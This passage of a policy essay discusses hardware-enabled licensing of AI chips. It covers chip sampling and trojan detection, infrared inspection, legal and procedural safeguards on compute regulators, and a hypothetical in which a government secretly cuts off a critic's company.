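Inspectors also have to check that the factory built the chips as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 chips had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 altered chips, but only about 10% with 100. Random sampling is therefore best at finding a switch hidden in many chips, which is also the kind that could do the most harm.

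The inspectors would still have to recognise the switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware trojan detection case study based on 4 different ICs* summarises a study in which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested how well this works. One team made small changes to four chip designs, for processes ranging from 90 to 28 nanometres, to stand in for hidden circuits. Another team compared the original design files with electron-microscope images of the finished chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the second team missed some changes on the smallest chips. The circuits in leading AI chips are much smaller still. Such comparisons also need advanced laboratory equipment and qualified experts, according to the study's abstract, posted by the cryptology researchers' association IACR (2022).

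A cheaper method leaves the chip intact. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes using infrared light and a lightly modified digital camera to photograph a chip's circuits through its back. The images are too coarse to show the smallest features, but they can rule out a block of extra circuitry big enough to defeat the chip's self-tests. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang reported that the method cannot pick out a single memory cell on a 22-nanometre chip but can set bounds on the number of cells in a block of memory, which is useful because secret code has to be stored in memory.

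These results favour putting the licence check in a separate, simpler processor, which could be made with an older manufacturing process that has larger features. But Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find it easier to disconnect a separate processor from the AI chip, while security circuits spread through the chip are harder to disable but also harder to audit. An owner who fears a foreign off-switch would probably prefer the separate processor, but a regulator who fears that the owner will disable the check might not. Inspection also does not prevent the misuse of a function that the chip openly has.

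### What the law can add

Sastry and colleagues want limits on compute controls written into statute where possible. A law could specify which kinds of control a regulator may use, what information it may demand and whom it may regulate. They would exclude consumer devices and small-scale computing from these controls. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would affect only large companies. They would also reserve advance controls, such as licences, for harms too large for a court to make the culprit pay for afterwards.

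A statutory exclusion is the legal counterpart of FlexHEG's baseline. The law can protect people before any new chips exist, and legislators can correct its mistakes. But they can also repeal it, whereas a baseline built into a chip would remain in place after a change of government.

Sastry and colleagues list procedural safeguards that would help against different kinds of failure. Public reports could expose a captured office by showing, for example, that it approved large developers in a day and made newcomers wait eight months. A period for public comment on draft rules is weaker protection, because the companies with the most at stake can afford to write the most comments. Consumer advocates inside the regulator could partly make up for that. An inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, could look into bribery or a secret order, and legal protection for whistleblowers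 would make it safer for staff to report wrongdoing. Judicial review would let an owner challenge a refusal.

Sastry and colleagues also want regulators to review their thresholds and lists at least once a year, because a control can soon become too loose or too strict. They point to the US programme that regulates dangerous germs and toxins, which by law must review its list at least every two years.

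Procedures take time, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a regulator needs some flexibility as the technology changes. Procedures also protect people only as well as the surrounding government allows. A president who can dismiss the inspector general may do so, and a gag order can keep the authority's staff from telling anyone what happened. A foreign chip owner may have no right to bring a case.

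### A secret order against one company

Suppose a country's licensing authority issues week-long licences, and a minister secretly orders it to cut off Northfield, a company whose founder has criticised the government. Under Petrie's basic design, the authority can do this without signing or sending anything. An official takes Northfield off the automated signer's list, and the company's 2,000 chips halt as their licences run out. The authority tells Northfield that its application is under technical review.

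In a verification-only scheme, the minister could not have stopped the chips this way. The authority could demand that Northfield prove something difficult and treat a refusal as suspicious. To stop Northfield's work, though, the government would have to send the police or cut the power, and people would notice. If the scheme used licences but had a baseline, Northfield's chips would keep running small jobs and approved models. Its research on new models would stop, but most of its customers might see no difference.

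If signatures were device-independent, as Buterin proposes, Northfield would copy the week's message from another company and keep running its chips. The minister could stop Northfield only by getting a signer to withhold permission from every industrial AI chip in the world.

Witness cosigning helps much less when the authority refuses a licence, because a refusal leaves no signature for witnesses to see or for a counter to number. Petrie and colleagues note that proving an authority has not issued a licence is technically harder than proving that it has. Northfield knows that its chips have stopped, but it needs evidence that the authority singled it out. A complete public log would show that the authority had renewed every other company's licences that week, which would rule out a general breakdown. The log would be more useful if the authority also had to record every application and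 give a reason for each refusal by a deadline, although it could still give a false reason.

Northfield could have an independent laboratory examine a few of the idle chips. If the chips matched the published design and had no valid licence, they almost certainly stopped because of the missing licences and not because of a hidden switch or a manufacturing fault. The examination would not restart the chips or reveal the minister's order.

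Northfield would have to go to court for that. If the statute listed the permitted grounds for refusal, a judge could ask which one applied and demand the authority's records. An engineer who had seen the signer's list change could also tell the inspector general, if the law protected her from the gag order. The judge could order the authority to renew the licences while the case continued, and Northfield might be running again within days. But if the statute allowed secret orders and kept judges from reviewing them, the chips would stay idle, even though everyone could see from the log that the authority had cut Northfield off.
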